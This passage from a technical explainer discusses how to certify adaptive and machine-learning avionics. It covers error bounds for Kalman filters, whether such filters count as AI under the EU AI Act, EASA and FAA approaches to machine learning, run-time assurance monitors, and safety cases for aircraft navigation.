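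The random-walk filter from earlier sections shows how a range limit can help. Suppose the filter may choose any gain between 0.39 and 0.62 at each step, and that neither the drift nor the sensor error ever exceeds 3 m. Once the initial error has died away, the estimation error can never exceed

(1 − 0.39)/0.39 × 3 + 3 ≈ 7.7 m

This bound holds for every possible sequence of gains, so using it doesn't require knowing what the filter has learned. However, it is looser than the 4.9 m bound for a fixed gain of 0.618.

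If a learned parameter leaves its range, the system could reset it to a fixed value in the middle of that range. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the sudden change might be dangerous in a flight controller, so they suggest shifting gradually between conventional and adaptive control. If damage has changed the aircraft enough, there may be no safe fixed value.

The researchers concluded that adaptive systems would not require major changes to the regulatory framework. That conclusion seems optimistic, because it depends on dividing the learned parameters into a manageable number of equivalent groups and measuring what fraction of them a set of tests had covered, and nobody knew how to do either. They also left part of their analysis of the objectives unfinished and recommended trying the method on a real system.

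In 2008, Jacklin reported that certification had kept flight controllers that learn out of commercial service. Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues still found none in commercial aircraft, although Boeing used adaptive control in a guided bomb. *Kalman-Filter-Based Adaptive Control* (Steck and Watkins, 2017) reports flight tests, on a general aviation aircraft, of an adaptive controller intended to cope with sensor noise and turbulence. The Kalman filter in such a controller is part of an adaptive system, so a certifier can't treat it like the fixed filter in the approach unit.

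### Is a Kalman filter artificial intelligence?

In the European Union, a system that legally counts as AI may face extra requirements on data, explanation and human oversight. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers machine-based systems with some autonomy that infer how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A Kalman filter runs without human help, infers a hidden state and predicts the next one, so it could fit a plain reading of this definition. Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to, so a filter that does not learn in service could still qualify.

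The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) favour a narrower reading. They interpret inferring "how to generate outputs" as something that happens mainly while developers build the system, through machine learning or through reasoning from encoded knowledge. They exclude several kinds of software:

- long-established methods such as linear regression
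- programs that follow fixed rules written by people
- some physics-based systems in which machine learning estimates parameters for an established model
- simple predictors, such as one that always forecasts last week's average temperature

The guidelines mention neither Kalman filters nor Bayesian estimation, so lawyers could argue over whether the guidelines cover them. The answer probably depends on how engineers obtained the filter's parameters.

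| Type of filter | Argument that it is AI | Argument that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers choose Q and R | It uses a model to infer and predict | People wrote all its rules, and the method dates from 1960 |
| An algorithm fits Q and R to recorded flights | It learned part of its behaviour from data | The data only supply parameters for an established physical model |
| The filter adjusts R in flight | Its response to the same reading changes with experience | It adjusts R by a fixed formula |
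| A neural network computes the gain | Developers trained it on examples | The prediction step is still conventional |

The argument against counting a filter as an AI system seems stronger for the filter in the first row. The Act's explanatory text excludes systems based only on rules that people defined, and a filter with a chosen Q and R comes close to that description. The argument is weakest for the filter in the last row, since the guidelines treat training on labelled examples as a standard AI technique. But the guidelines warn against applying the definition mechanically, and they are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

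In its 2024 guidance, EASA used a broader definition of AI, taken from a 2021 draft of the AI Act, that included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and "statistical approaches". The draft's annex listed Bayesian estimation alongside statistical approaches, so a Kalman filter probably counted as AI under that text. The final Act does not contain the list. However, EASA's detailed guidance in 2024 applied only to machine learning.

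EASA's first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, are similarly limited in scope. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning. A filter with hand-chosen parameters would therefore fall outside them even if a court decided it was AI. The case in the second row of the table is less clear. Expectation maximisation fits Q and R to unlabelled flight records, which resembles unsupervised learning, but engineers have long regarded it as ordinary parameter estimation.

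The classification would not change the permitted failure rate. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. An approach unit would have the same alert limit and integrity risk under either classification, but its manufacturer might have to provide different evidence.

### European and American rules for machine learning

Freezing a learned system before it enters service avoids many problems of adaptation. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a neural network that converts sensor readings into a fuel quantity. Engineers trained it with a detailed simulation, fixed its parameters, and then proved a limit on how much its output could vary between tested readings.

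For example, if the output can change by no more than 3 kg for each millimetre of fuel height, and every possible reading lies within 1 mm of a tested one, the output is always within 3 kg of its value at the nearest tested reading. This works well for a few inputs, but with ten sensors and 100 test values each, a complete grid would need 10²⁰ tests.

EASA and the FAA are both starting with models that stop learning before service, but their approaches differ. EASA is writing general rules first. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which it says responds to the AI Act's requirements for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, also unpublished at that point, will apply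 the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA plans to change its rules on aircrew, air traffic services and aerodromes, among others.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released further draft guidance, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a human may be absent during operation. Engineers can train a system by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, so including reinforcement learning does not mean allowing systems to learn in flight.

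Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for early applicants, EASA will accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and will not accept machine learning in items that need level A or B. A neural network that computed the gain in the approach unit would be ineligible because the unit's software needs level B. The network would not qualify for a lower level just because it is a small part of the filter.

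The FAA is developing its approach through individual projects. It uses issue papers, which record how a particular applicant will show compliance when existing methods don't fit. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI. Collins Aerospace used the issue paper process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A wrong recommendation has only minor consequences, so the software had to meet level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence required, including a description of the training data and tests of the network's accuracy.

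Industry committees are writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It describes how to manage data, train and verify a model, and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it as under development. EUROCAE says a separate study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

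The FAA is concerned that the standard focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on evaluating the finished model. It wants applicants to measure properties like the expected error, the confidence in that figure, and the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. The objection is reasonable because a careful development process can reduce mistakes but does not produce an error bound, as the example of the filter with the wrong gyroscope variance showed.

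EASA asks applicants for quantified bounds on how well a model performs on new data. This is hard to do with the available theory, even at level C, where a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. The PAC-Bayes calculation in an earlier section bounded the error rate at 1.5 in 100,000 cases after a million independent tests without a mistake. A detector that processes one image a second could meet that bound and still make an error every 19 hours on average. A tracker may ignore isolated errors, but the applicant would then have to show that the errors are isolated.

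### Run-time monitors

Engineers can add a simpler function that limits the harm when a complex function is wrong, instead of proving that the complex function is always right. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes one version, Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft within a safe region, and a certified controller takes over if the aircraft reaches the edge. The monitor that triggers the switch can define the edge with a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity used to prove that an adaptive controller is stable.

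ASTM F3269, an industry standard, sets out a general form of this design for aircraft systems, which it calls run-time assurance. A monitor watches a complex function and can switch control to a recovery function. Developers cannot thoroughly verify the complex function, but they do thoroughly verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

The monitor must act early enough for recovery to succeed. Suppose a certified autopilot can recover safely from anywhere within 30 m of the planned altitude, the untrusted one can move away at up to 2 m/s, and switching takes 3 seconds. The monitor must then act before the aircraft is 24 m from its planned altitude. But the monitor has only an estimate of the altitude, so if the protection level is 10 m, it must act when the *estimated* deviation reaches 14 m. If a common fault has made the estimate wrong by 20 m, the aircraft could already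 be 34 m away by then, too far for a safe recovery.

A monitor that checks an estimator also needs its own error bound. Suppose a learned filter supplies the altitude on an approach with a 35 m alert limit, and the monitor rejects its output whenever it differs by more than 15 m from a simpler reference estimate. An accepted altitude can then be wrong by more than 35 m only if the reference is wrong by more than 20 m. This argument, which solution separation also uses, requires a bound on the reference's error but no understanding of the learned filter.

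Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that the learned filter makes such a large error on one approach in 10,000 and the monitor is allowed to miss one in 1,000 of those errors. If the reference error is Gaussian and independent of the filter's, its standard deviation must be about 6 m or less to meet that limit. At 6 m, though, noise in the reference alone would exceed the 15 m threshold in more than 1% of independent comparisons. The pilot would then lose guidance far too often, so a usable monitor needs a more accurate reference.

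The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the two estimates fail independently. If both use the same satellite signals, a fault can shift them by the same amount and leave no difference for the monitor to detect. If such faults cause 1% of the learned filter's large errors, the monitor misses at least that 1%, so the risk is at least 10⁻⁶, ten times the permitted level, even if the monitor's software is perfect. Using different software with the same antenna would not help. A monitor that examines only the filter's innovations can also miss a constant sensor bias.

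Recovery also has to be possible. On an approach, the system can withdraw its guidance and the pilot can climb away, but a damaged aircraft may have no such option. Its certified controller was designed for an undamaged aircraft and may be unable to fly it, so the aircraft needs the adaptive controller just when the usual safe region no longer applies. Removing the limits on the adaptive controller would give it more freedom, but would require an automatic or manual switch to remove them at the right time. Rushby thinks an automatic switch of this kind is impossible to certify, and expects that pilots would never use a manual one.

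### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend starting the approval of an adaptive system with a safety case and deriving the requirements from it.

For the approach unit, the main claim might be that a dangerous vertical error occurs without warning on no more than one approach in ten million. Engineers would divide this into claims about normal errors, satellite faults, inertial faults and software. They could support the claim about normal errors with overbounds fitted to recorded errors, the one about satellite faults with fault rates and detection tests, and the one about software with the DO-178C evidence. Each claim has assumptions, such as a maximum correlation time for the satellite errors. Writing the assumptions down helps reviewers notice one that every team thought another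 had checked.

A safety case can still be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer who tries to disprove a safety case's claims can reduce this danger.

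Operators can also test the assumptions in service, often much sooner than they could test the main claim. Suppose the safety case for a navigation unit assumes one satellite fault per 10,000 hours and concludes that a dangerous undetected error will occur once in ten million hours. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a month should have about ten faults a month. If it has 25, the assumed rate is almost certainly too low, and the operator learns this within weeks, whereas the dangerous error might not occur for eight years.
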